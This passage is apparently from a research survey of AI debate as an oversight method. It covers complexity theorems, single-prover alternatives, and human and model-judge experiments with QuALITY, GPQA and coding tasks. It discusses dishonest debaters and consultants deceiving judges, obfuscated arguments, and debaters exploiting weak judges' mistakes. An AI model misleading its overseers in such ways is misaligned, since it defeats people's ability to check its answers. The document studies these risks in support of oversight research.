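With K equal to 1, d is 150 and d² is 22,500. With the natural logarithm, which the proof uses, r is about 19.9 million answers to the same question. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving had assumed a year earlier, one person would need more than 800 years of full-time work to supply them. With K equal to 5, as in the majority vote among a thousand raters, r is about 500 million, so asking the thousand raters directly would be far easier.

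Much of this comes from the proof technique, a general inequality about random samples that simplifies the analysis but overstates how many samples the judge needs. An ordinary polling calculation with the same margins and chance of error gives about two million. That is still far too many, because measuring opinion to within a tenth of a percentage point takes a great many samples by any method. The theorem describes how the work grows for very long tasks, but it does not give a usable estimate of the work a training run would need.

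The paper advises readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the ones in the researchers' version of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to the code's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version covers the protocol's correctness, counts only oracle queries as time, and leaves out memory use. It also takes its random numbers from outside the debate, so it does not check the procedure in which the two debaters produce them together. Its stability condition is slightly less demanding than the paper's, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

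In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) told other Lean users that the result was "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". He formalised it mainly to learn Lean, but also to have the basic definitions in place for later results. He expected those results to involve several oracles, including one for rules of thumb that a machine has learned and people lack. A computer-checked proof makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but the theorem's assumptions about people and models still need a different kind of evidence.

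### What the theorems assume

The most restrictive assumption is that Alice can write out a complete argument in steps that people can judge. In the contract example, a lawyer could assess each clause. But a model that has learned to recognise dangerous contracts from millions of examples may have no such argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some computations cannot be divided into human-sized steps. Human thought is a kind of computation, and computer scientists widely believe that any reasonable computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. If so, a human-checkable version of the model's reasoning always exists, but it can be too long to be practical. If the human version takes the square of the number of steps, a million steps of machine reasoning become a trillion. The post suggests a case in which the written argument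 would be about as long as all the data used to train the model.

One remedy, expanding only the part of the argument that Bob disputes, is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving later designed a separate protocol for these.

The theory also requires the debaters to predict human judgement very accurately. With K equal to 1, an honest Alice must estimate the share of people who would say yes to within a twelfth of a percentage point at every step. She can do this in the theory because she can consult the oracle as often as she likes. A real model has only its own estimate of human opinion, and if that estimate is slightly wrong, an honest model could lose to an opponent with a better one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether the result would hold for debaters with an approximately correct oracle.

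Errors that people share are a more serious problem. The random oracle allows for disagreement among raters, but the theory defines the right answer by what they tend to say. If 90% of people overlook a statistical mistake, an honest Alice will correctly predict that they will see nothing wrong, and Bob cannot win by pointing it out. Even rare errors of this kind can do a lot of damage, because a dishonest debater can look for the one step in a million where people are reliably wrong and make the debate depend on it. In practice the judge would often be a reward model, which would add its own mistakes. The paper leaves open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that gives wrong answers to a limited set of questions.

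### How much a judge has to read

The 2023 paper counts the questions put to people. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving (by then at the UK AI Security Institute) and colleagues instead counted the bits the judge has to read, whether from the debate or the original question. They called the smallest sufficient number a problem's debate query complexity.

If the answer depends on the whole input, the number of bits the judge must read grows at least logarithmically with the input's length, whatever the protocol. Where the judge looks next can depend on the bits already read, so there are two possible places after one bit, four after two, and eight after three. Across all possible routes, a judge who reads q bits can reach fewer than 2^q places. If the answer can depend on any of a million bits, the routes must cover all of them, which requires reading about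 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random reduces this number by at most about three.

Debate comes close to this minimum by applying cross-examination to the judge's own work. If the judge would normally apply a long procedure to the whole debate, Alice instead writes out every step as the judge would have carried it out, and Bob points to a step that she got wrong. For a procedure of m steps, the judge reads only log₂ m + 3 bits, by the same count that gave 23 bits for a million steps.

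The theorem shows that a problem has a debate in which the judge reads a logarithmic number of bits if and only if it belongs to PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger version of PSPACE in which the judge may also use a fixed table of hints for each input length. According to the paper's conclusion, the judge reads around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That figure is the minimum, but the number stays small for longer procedures. If the judge's procedure takes the cube of the input length, or 10¹⁸ steps, the formula gives 63 bits.

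It would be hard to prove that any natural problem needs much more. A proof that a problem in NP with n input bits requires reading log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that every circuit solving the problem has at least 8n logic gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n, and complexity theorists have been trying to improve it for decades.

These savings still depend on the old assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They also assume that the judge is a fixed procedure whose every step both debaters know, which is not true of a person or a large language model. The paper lists limited debaters, opaque judges and questions of human values as open problems. The 2023 theorems handle limited debaters and human judgement, but nobody has yet combined them with the 2026 bound on how much the judge reads.

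### Replacing two provers with one

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked whether the opponent is necessary. Debate requires two models with equal abilities and proper incentives, one of which tells the truth, and they doubted that developers could count on these conditions. Because the impossibility results rule out a single-prover method that works for every task involving a black box, they looked for restrictions under which one would work.

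The main restriction is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output. For example, a meta-analysis is 0.01-robust if it would reach the same conclusion after any 1% of its human judgements were reversed. Deciding whether the number of yes answers is odd is not robust, because changing one answer reverses the result.

Robustness makes spot checks useful again. In the most efficient protocol for robust tasks, the prover records every question to the oracle and every answer, then sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. After that, the prover can reveal any entry on request but cannot change one without being caught. The prover then gives a short proof that the computation reaches the claimed result with those answers. Classical methods can be used for this proof because the oracle is no longer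 involved once its answers are on the list. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the real oracle those questions.

The verifier asks about 2/ε questions however long the computation is, or 200 when ε is 0.01. If more than 1% of the listed answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most about 14%, and repeating the protocol reduces it further. If 1% or fewer are false, robustness ensures they do not affect the result. The method assumes a cheater with limited computing power who cannot break the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give versions that withstand cheaters with unlimited computing power, but the number of questions then grows with the number of successive rounds in which one human answer determines what to ask next.

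The figure of 200 is not directly comparable with the 2023 protocol's 20 million, because the oracle here always gives the same answer to the same question. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would help with careless mistakes but not with mistakes that most people make, and debate has the same weakness.

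They also found a protocol that needs only one question when the oracle behaves like a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so if the prover's answers come from the wrong one, a check at a random point will almost certainly expose it. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, but the random point usually won't correspond to an actual entry. With human judgement, the point wouldn't correspond to a meaningful question, so there would be nothing to ask a rater.

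For human oversight, then, the single-prover approach depends on robustness, and Chen and colleagues did not test which real tasks have it. They also assumed that the verifier starts with a description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. They left open what to do when people want an AI system to perform a task that they could not have described themselves.

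## Early tests with judges who could not read the source text, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, researchers at New York University (NYU) began testing whether reading a debate makes people more likely to choose the right answer, which theorems about debate do not show. They needed questions that the debaters could answer but the judge could not, and they had to know the answers themselves to mark the judge's verdicts.

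### Arguing over a story

The questions in these tests came from *QuALITY*, a reading test. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to compose its multiple-choice questions about texts a few thousand words long, most of them old science fiction stories. Five people tried each question with 40 seconds to search the text, and the question counted as hard if most of them got it wrong. About half of the 6,737 questions counted as hard. Groups of three people who could read the whole text got 89.1% of the hard questions right by majority vote.

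For each debate, the researchers keep the right answer and whichever of the three wrong ones looks most plausible. Each debater defends one. The debaters can read the story, while the judge sees only their arguments and short quotations that software has checked against the text. This design is called information asymmetry. As in the 2018 experiment with digits, the missing information stands in for a gap in ability. Obscure fiction works well because general knowledge doesn't help the judge guess what happens in it.

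In one story, an alien ship carries off a group of humans, and the judge had to decide what the ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. One writer argued for each answer, and both quoted the line in which the ship's machine warns that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the right answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The other argued that wanting captives undamaged is typical of bounty hunters. The quotation is genuine, but a judge who cannot read the story still has to decide which writer to believe about the rest of it.

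### One turn and two turns

The first two tests were less strict, because the judges could look at the story briefly. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) collected 2,944 arguments from 14 writers, one for each side of about 1,470 questions. Each argument came with up to three quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to answer each question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well.

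The quotations improved the judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On the roughly half of the questions whose wrong answers had been vetted most thoroughly, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Nearly a quarter of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues thought debate might need a second turn, in which each side could attack what the other had written.

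Later the same year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 trial judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. After both turns, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% without any arguments. When the researchers changed the payments to discourage guessing, judges were right 64.7% of the time with arguments and 66.7% without. None of these differences was statistically significant. Careless writing probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers' average ratings for the arguments were above 7 out of 10 and at least 85% of the counter-arguments they checked responded to the other side.

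### Skilled debaters and the consultancy baseline

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed the earlier setup by hiding the story from judges, letting them question the debaters, and letting them decide when to stop. The researchers suspected that the earlier judges had learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments. They also thought that a debater who might always face another reply would have more reason not to lie. The 19 participants, all employed by NYU for the study or as researchers, took turns debating and judging. Twelve came from the university's debating team.

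The judge finished by giving a probability to each answer. If p was the probability given to the right answer and t the number of times the judge had prolonged the debate, the judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who gives each answer a 50% chance at the start scores −1. A judge who is 95% confident in one answer loses less than 0.1 if right but 4.3 if wrong, so judges can expect a lower score if they overstate their confidence.

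Michael and colleagues also introduced the comparison with consultancy that later studies adopted. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who must argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of material per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, because the consultant sets out to mislead the judge whenever the assigned answer is wrong. The even split also makes the accuracies easy to compare, because a judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time, the same as by guessing.

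Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies with people. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%. Judges did better with less evidence, presumably because a claim that an informed opponent has failed to refute is more reliable than one that nobody could challenge. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Consultancy judges scored −1.24 on average, so they would have scored higher by declaring a toss-up at the start.

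Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. More skilled experts should make the first problem rarer and the second more common, although better debaters would also be better at lying. These percentages come from only about two dozen errors in each setting.

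The comparison was not tightly controlled, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, when some of the participants had changed. After adjustment for differences between judges, the advantage of debate was only just statistically significant. Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, said in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that he found the 84% accuracy partly reassuring and partly worrying. After months of practice and discussion, judges were still confidently wrong on 6 or 7% of the questions.

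Debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy when OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. About a third of the material GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people, and it seldom responded to its opponent's arguments. GPT-4 was also unconvincing as a consultant when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. Adding an opponent to expose false arguments helps little if judges can already recognize them.

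### Language models learn to persuade

Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got debate to work with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and made it more persuasive without training it. On each turn it wrote 16 arguments, and another copy that could not see the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds and had the same 900-word limit as consultancies. In the main test, 21 human judges made 953 judgments about 47 questions. The researchers also used language models as judges and confirmed debate's advantage over consultancy on a larger set of 400 questions.

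| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | Not tested |

The figure for humans given only the question comes from a separate test with 24 questions. With human judges, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points, as it had with human debaters at NYU. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that the models had become good enough at debating for results to appear. That may not be the whole explanation, because debate already beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first pilot, which used the older GPT-4 and no selection of arguments. Their prompts and the fixed number of rounds may also have helped.

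They then tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They made 20 debaters from four models, with different amounts of selection and revision, and had them compete on 291 questions. Each debater received an Elo rating like a chess player's, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings depended only on whom the judge believed, so nobody needed to know the right answers. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the AI judge found the right answer. Better debaters were more convincing on both sides, but their advantage was greater when they defended the truth. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate.

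This is the best support in these studies for the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. A developer training a very capable system could observe which debater wins but not which is right, so it matters that judges' accuracy rose with debaters' win rates. But Khan and colleagues only selected among arguments that existing models produced. Those models had been through RLHF, which tends to make them honest, and on many other sets of questions they conceded when assigned a wrong answer. The researchers did not know whether the result would hold for a model disposed to deceive.

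It is also unclear how much the arguing contributed. The AI judge was most accurate when the AI debaters could supply only quotations, less accurate when they could also comment on them, and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had found a similar pattern with people. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 of 16 human judges said they relied mostly on quotations, and in two thirds of the wrong debate verdicts the honest side had chosen its quotations badly. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having two opposed parties search the story for evidence. Opposition still matters, since the human consultants at NYU had supplied more quotations than the debaters, but their judges were less accurate.

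Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to the accuracy of human judges and slightly reduced the accuracy of AI judges. This surprised Khan and colleagues. It also counts against Irving's view that a silent judge was a mistake, at least for questions about a story.

### Why consultancy may be too easy to beat

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael pointed out that Khan and colleagues' AI judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge will be right in about 90% of the cases where the consultant defends the truth and 10% of the others, for an average of 50%. The gap between 54% and 76% therefore partly measures the judge's tendency to side with the consultant, so the ten-point gap for human judges is better evidence.

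The 50/50 split is a problem even with a sensible judge. If an AI assistant chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time, somebody who always believes it will also be right 90% of the time, which is better than any debate result above. Consultancy makes the assistant defend the wrong answer in half of the cases, so the same person would be right only half the time. This is reasonable as a worst case, but a method that beats it might still be worse than trusting an ordinary assistant. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the AI choose which answer to defend, while training it to be as convincing as possible.

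Another remedy is to give the judge a consultant for each answer, without letting the two respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) found that, with debaters trained to win, this reduced debate's lead on hard questions from 9.0 points to 3.7. DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) called ordinary consultancy "a weak baseline to beat" and suggested that it would be stronger evidence if debate clearly beat the judge's own unaided answers. In the reading tests, debate can also easily beat this second baseline, because a judge who knows nothing about the story will benefit from almost any genuine quotation.

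### When only the facts are missing

Hiding a story from a judge withholds information but doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning. The judge could often answer the question alone if shown the right three paragraphs, so these experiments mainly test whether competition leads the debaters to reveal them. That would be useful in a case like the supply contract. But someone checking a long mathematical proof may have every line and still be unable to find the mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect very capable systems to surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in knowledge, and hiding a text from the judge does not reproduce the gaps in reasoning and creativity.

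Khan and colleagues had little success with debate when there was no hidden text. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge on ten standard question sets, debate did worse than simpler ways of prompting a single model on every set except TruthfulQA. Claude 2, a weaker model made by Anthropic, did no better on general-knowledge questions after reading a debate between two copies of GPT-4 than alone. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments.

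Using stories to test debate has other limits. Every round reveals more of the text, and Bowman noted that a long enough debate would quote all of it, so the judge could ignore the debaters and just read. The NYU judges nearly always started close to 50–50, so their results are weak evidence of how debate would work on people who already hold strong opinions. Michael and colleagues also doubted that a few quotations can back up every kind of expertise. An expert's intuition may rest on thousands of examples, none of which would persuade a judge by itself.

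## DeepMind's 2024 test of weaker models judging stronger ones

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran debates on nine sets of questions to test debate on more than stories hidden from the judge. In six of the sets, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so any advantage the debaters had came from greater ability. The debaters were copies of a strong language model, and the judge was usually a weaker model.

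The judges were models because people would have been too slow and expensive for an experiment that took about five million calls to language models. Kenton and colleagues presented the results at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They studied inference-only debate, prompting existing models to argue without training them on the outcome of debates. The theory's guarantees apply only to debaters that have finished such training, so this experiment could show at most whether training models to debate looked worthwhile.

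### The questions and the six protocols

The researchers turned every question into a choice between two answers and sampled 128 questions from each set.

| Type | Question sets | What the debaters have that a weaker judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY (stories), BoolQ (Wikipedia articles), GPQA with an expert's explanation | A text, and greater ability |
| Closed | MMLU (school and college subjects), TruthfulQA, GSM8K (arithmetic), PrOntoQA (logic), GPQA (hard science) | Greater ability only |
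| Multimodal | MMMU (college questions with pictures) | Nothing, since the only judge was the debaters' own model |

The researchers had to adapt some of these sets. A typical GSM8K problem is to work out how many hours someone will take to read 120 pages, given the time they take to read 8. The two answers are short computer programs, one of which calculates the wrong number. In PrOntoQA, the judge gets a list of facts such as "Fae is a cat" and has to pick the valid one of two chains of reasoning. The researchers made the invalid chain by swapping "is" and "is not" throughout the valid one.

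The test uses two versions of GPQA, a set of science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. In the extractive version, the debaters can read and quote from an expert's explanation of the right answer, but the judge cannot see the explanation itself. Researchers can therefore compare results on the same questions with and without a hidden text. However, the only text the dishonest debater can quote explains why its answer is wrong.

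Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small, openly released Google model), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the older Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's latest argument until the next round. For each turn, a debater drafted four arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. The judge never saw the reasoning the debaters did before writing.

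Kenton and colleagues compared six ways of reaching a verdict:

1. The judge answers alone, without any hidden text.
2. The judge answers alone after reading the text. This applies only to extractive questions.
3. In consultancy, one model defends an assigned answer and the judge questions it. The researchers ran every question twice, once for each answer.
4. In debate, two models defend opposite answers.
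5. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it thinks is right.
6. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it thinks is right and the other has to oppose it.

### Debate compared with the judge's own answer

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three types of question. The evidence is less clear for the picture questions, because Kenton and colleagues call the difference significant in their main text but not in an appendix. A harder test for debate is whether it makes judges more accurate than they are alone.

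| Judge | Extractive questions: debate compared with judge alone | Closed questions: debate compared with judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the judge could not see the text, debate helped every judge except the weakest. This extends Khan and colleagues' result for stories to other texts and models. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it read the text itself, so giving a weak judge a short article works better than having two strong models argue about it.

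When there was no hidden text, GPT-3.5 was the only one of the four judges to gain significantly from debate (p = 0.037), and the evidence for that gain is weak. If debate made no difference to any of the judges and the four tests were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance of at least one p-value that low. On the picture questions, the difference between debate and the judge's own answer was not significant (p = 0.11).

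Kenton and colleagues considered the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges the most informative. They thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no weakness as a judge for the debaters to make up for. It seems right to set aside the Gemini Pro 1.5 results, but the Gemma 7B results are harder to dismiss, because it matters if debate stops working when the gap between judge and debaters gets too wide.

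### When the AI chooses its own side

The two open protocols avoid the artificial 50/50 split between right and wrong answers. When asked directly, Gemini Pro 1.5 correctly answered 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of those with pictures. The main concern for oversight is how the protocols handle the questions it got wrong.

In open consultancy, the judges were about as likely to side with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they followed the model's choice less often, rejecting somewhat more of its right answers but many more of its wrong ones.

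This advantage may not show up in overall accuracy. On the extractive questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

But a judge can be accurate and still be useless for training. Suppose a model answers 100 closed questions and gets 84 right. A judge who accepts every answer is 84% accurate, but it rewards right and wrong answers equally, so training doesn't favour right answers. Suppose a second judge instead accepts 85% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. This judge is only 79% accurate, but it rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, so training will favour right answers. The acceptance rates are made up, but the example shows why Kenton and colleagues cared most about whether the judge detects the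 stronger model's wrong answers.

The open protocols differed less from the ordinary ones than their names suggest. For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing transcripts, selecting those in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. For open debate, they used the same debates and marked the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own. The models were therefore still instructed to defend a particular answer. Roger's proposal in *Open consultancy* also depends on training the AI to be as convincing as possible, which Kenton and colleagues did not do. The experiment shows that consultants easily misled these judges when the model's own answer was wrong, but it does not test Roger's proposal.

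Judges were about equally accurate with open and ordinary consultants when the consultant defended the right answer. When it defended a wrong answer, judges were less accurate if the model believed that answer. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, experiments that assign wrong answers at random make oversight look easier than it is, since developers need to catch the mistakes a model makes by itself.

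"On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs" suggested a fully open version of debate, in which both debaters choose which answer to defend and may choose the same one. The original 2018 game had allowed this, but most experiments since then had not.

### More turns, better arguments and stronger debaters

Kenton and colleagues also varied the set-up to find out what made debate work better. Most of the changes had little effect:

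- Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy.
- Choosing the best of four arguments instead of using the first one made debaters more persuasive but did not noticeably improve the verdicts.
- Showing the judge up to six worked examples did not help significantly.
- Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made the verdicts worse.
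- Letting the second debater see the first one's argument before replying made no significant difference.
- Running each question again with the order of the answers reversed left average accuracy unchanged, although judges often favoured a particular position, and did so more in debates than elsewhere.

The result on reasoning surprised the researchers. They suggested that when a weak judge works through a problem itself, it may ignore better reasoning the debaters have supplied.

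The first two results matter most for the theory. Debate is supposed to work through replies, as in the contract example. If one round works as well as three, the judges are probably not getting much from the replies. Khan and colleagues had already found that extra rounds did not help with stories. Kenton and colleagues called their result a mildly negative sign, but thought that trained debaters might learn to use later turns better. DeepMind researchers found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that an extra turn helped more when the judge was weaker.

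The best-of-four result is also a warning about training models to win debates. Picking the most persuasive of four drafts roughly approximates that training, and here it made debaters more likely to win without improving the judge's accuracy.

To measure persuasiveness more directly, the researchers had five debaters argue against one another in one-turn debates. Four were the models used as judges, and the fifth was Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-four selection. They sampled 512 pairings and gave each debater an Elo rating based on how often Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, sided with it. They also rated each debater separately for defending right and wrong answers.

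All five debaters were more convincing when they defended the right answer. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive, but the pattern was much less clear here. On extractive questions, the advantage grew slightly, and stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. On closed questions, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy changed little. Kenton and colleagues thought this might be because a judge that can see the whole problem depends less on the debaters.

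Another possible explanation is that the debaters could give the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, little new information on closed questions, because it was at least as capable as all of them. The researchers repeated the test with the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge and got broadly similar results, although Gemma 7B's arguments did relatively better. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, which Kenton and colleagues suspected was a bias towards models from the judge's own family. With only five debaters, such a bias could easily obscure the relationship between skill and accuracy.

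### How far the judges were to blame

Debate did not clearly improve on the judge's own answers for every kind of question, and judges who saw a debate were much less accurate than judges who had read the text. Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic, partly because the debaters had not been trained to debate.

This is a good reason not to give up on debate, but it isn't evidence for debate. Training might teach honest debaters to explain the decisive point more clearly, but it might also teach dishonest ones to hide it. As in Khan and colleagues' study, the debaters had been through RLHF and may have been poor liars, which would make debate look more effective than it is. The researchers wanted to repeat the study with models trained to be helpful but not honest.

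Their second reason was that the judges were not used to judging debates. Users mostly ask language models direct questions, and developers mostly choose training methods by how well the resulting models answer them. Reading an argument between two parties and picking the winner is less familiar to the models. Some extra training on debates might therefore remove this handicap, as ordinary training had presumably done for direct questions.

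Kenton and colleagues found some support for this when they read 24 closed-question debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had given the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error itself. Often the debate did expose the error, because the honest debater pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to act on it.

The 12 debates from TruthfulQA went wrong for more varied reasons. Six involved ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater had interpreted in a way that suited its answer. In two debates the honest debater argued badly, in two more the judge was led to focus on only part of the question, and in one the judge made a logical error. The last debate depended on a fact that the judge could not check. Better judging would help with some of these problems, but no judge can reliably pick the correct answer to a question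 that has two reasonable interpretations.

The logic puzzle results leave open whether a judge who cannot follow a correct rebuttal needs practice at reading debates or is too weak at logic. Training could fix either problem, but a judge with better logic might then solve the puzzle without a debate. Training would show that debate itself is useful only if it improved the judge's verdicts on debates more than the answers the judge reaches alone.

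In their October 2024 summary of the team's recent work, Shah and colleagues listed three results that had fallen short of expectations. Judges who heard a debate about a hidden text did significantly worse than judges who had read it, though in theory they should do about as well or even better. When there was no hidden text, weak judges did no better with debates than without them. This is slightly harsher than the paper, which had found a marginal gain for GPT-3.5. There was also only limited evidence that stronger debaters make judges much more accurate, an effect they wrote "we really need" if debate is to succeed in the long run.

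The researchers thought that the debaters' arguments were quite good and that the models were bad at judging them. They planned to train AI judges to decide more like people do, then train the debaters through debate, and finally check whether the gaps had closed. Training the judges first makes sense because otherwise the debaters would have learned to exploit the judges' mistakes.

The summary also called this line of research amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues used the term to mean supervision of a single situation that is as close as possible to what a human would provide if they completely understood why the AI system produced its output. They avoided the more common term "scalable oversight" because it can suggest supervising many situations, as a monitoring system does. Amplified oversight was one of the team's three big bets, which had changed little since the previous year's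 slides.

Parts of the 2022 plan other than debate were also still in use. Shah and colleagues described a *Nature* paper led by Sebastian Farquhar as a very simple case of cross-examination, because it used the consistency of a model's answers to predict which were false. They also repeated the plan's warning that good supervision in training does not guarantee good behaviour in a new situation.

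Whether AI judges are a good substitute for people is an open question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), debate helped human judges. Among AI judges with no added conditioning, it significantly helped only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and several open-source models less accurate. This supports the idea that Kenton and colleagues' judges were a poor guide to how people would do. The paper also suggests that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate, because a judge close to the debaters' level has little to gain and a very weak one cannot assess their arguments. This explanation fits the 2024 results for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, but the researchers considered it tentative because their experiment did not vary the gap directly.

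### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to predict which judges would benefit from debate. Like Kenton and colleagues, they trained no models and let the judge see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model has to work out a rule and produce the correct grid.

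Their debates were more open than DeepMind's. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the judge saw only the proposer's argument. It avoided the usual handicap of consultancy because the proposer never had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

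The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy rewards a judge who gives the same verdict every time. For each verdict, F1 combines precision P (the share of those verdicts that are correct) and recall R (the share of relevant cases the judge finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that labels them all correct is 70% accurate. Its F1 is about 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only about 0.41.

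| Problems | Debaters and judge | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
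| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The three large gains were statistically significant and the other two changes were not. The first figure depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. They also gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems, to check whether the benefit of debate came only from using more computing power. Adding the second consultant did not close the gap with debate.

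In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic told it. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, even though it was better at solving the problems, and the judges stopped checking. Among its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of cases when it heard only from the proposer. When there was also a critic, it did so in 16 to 31% of cases and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it.

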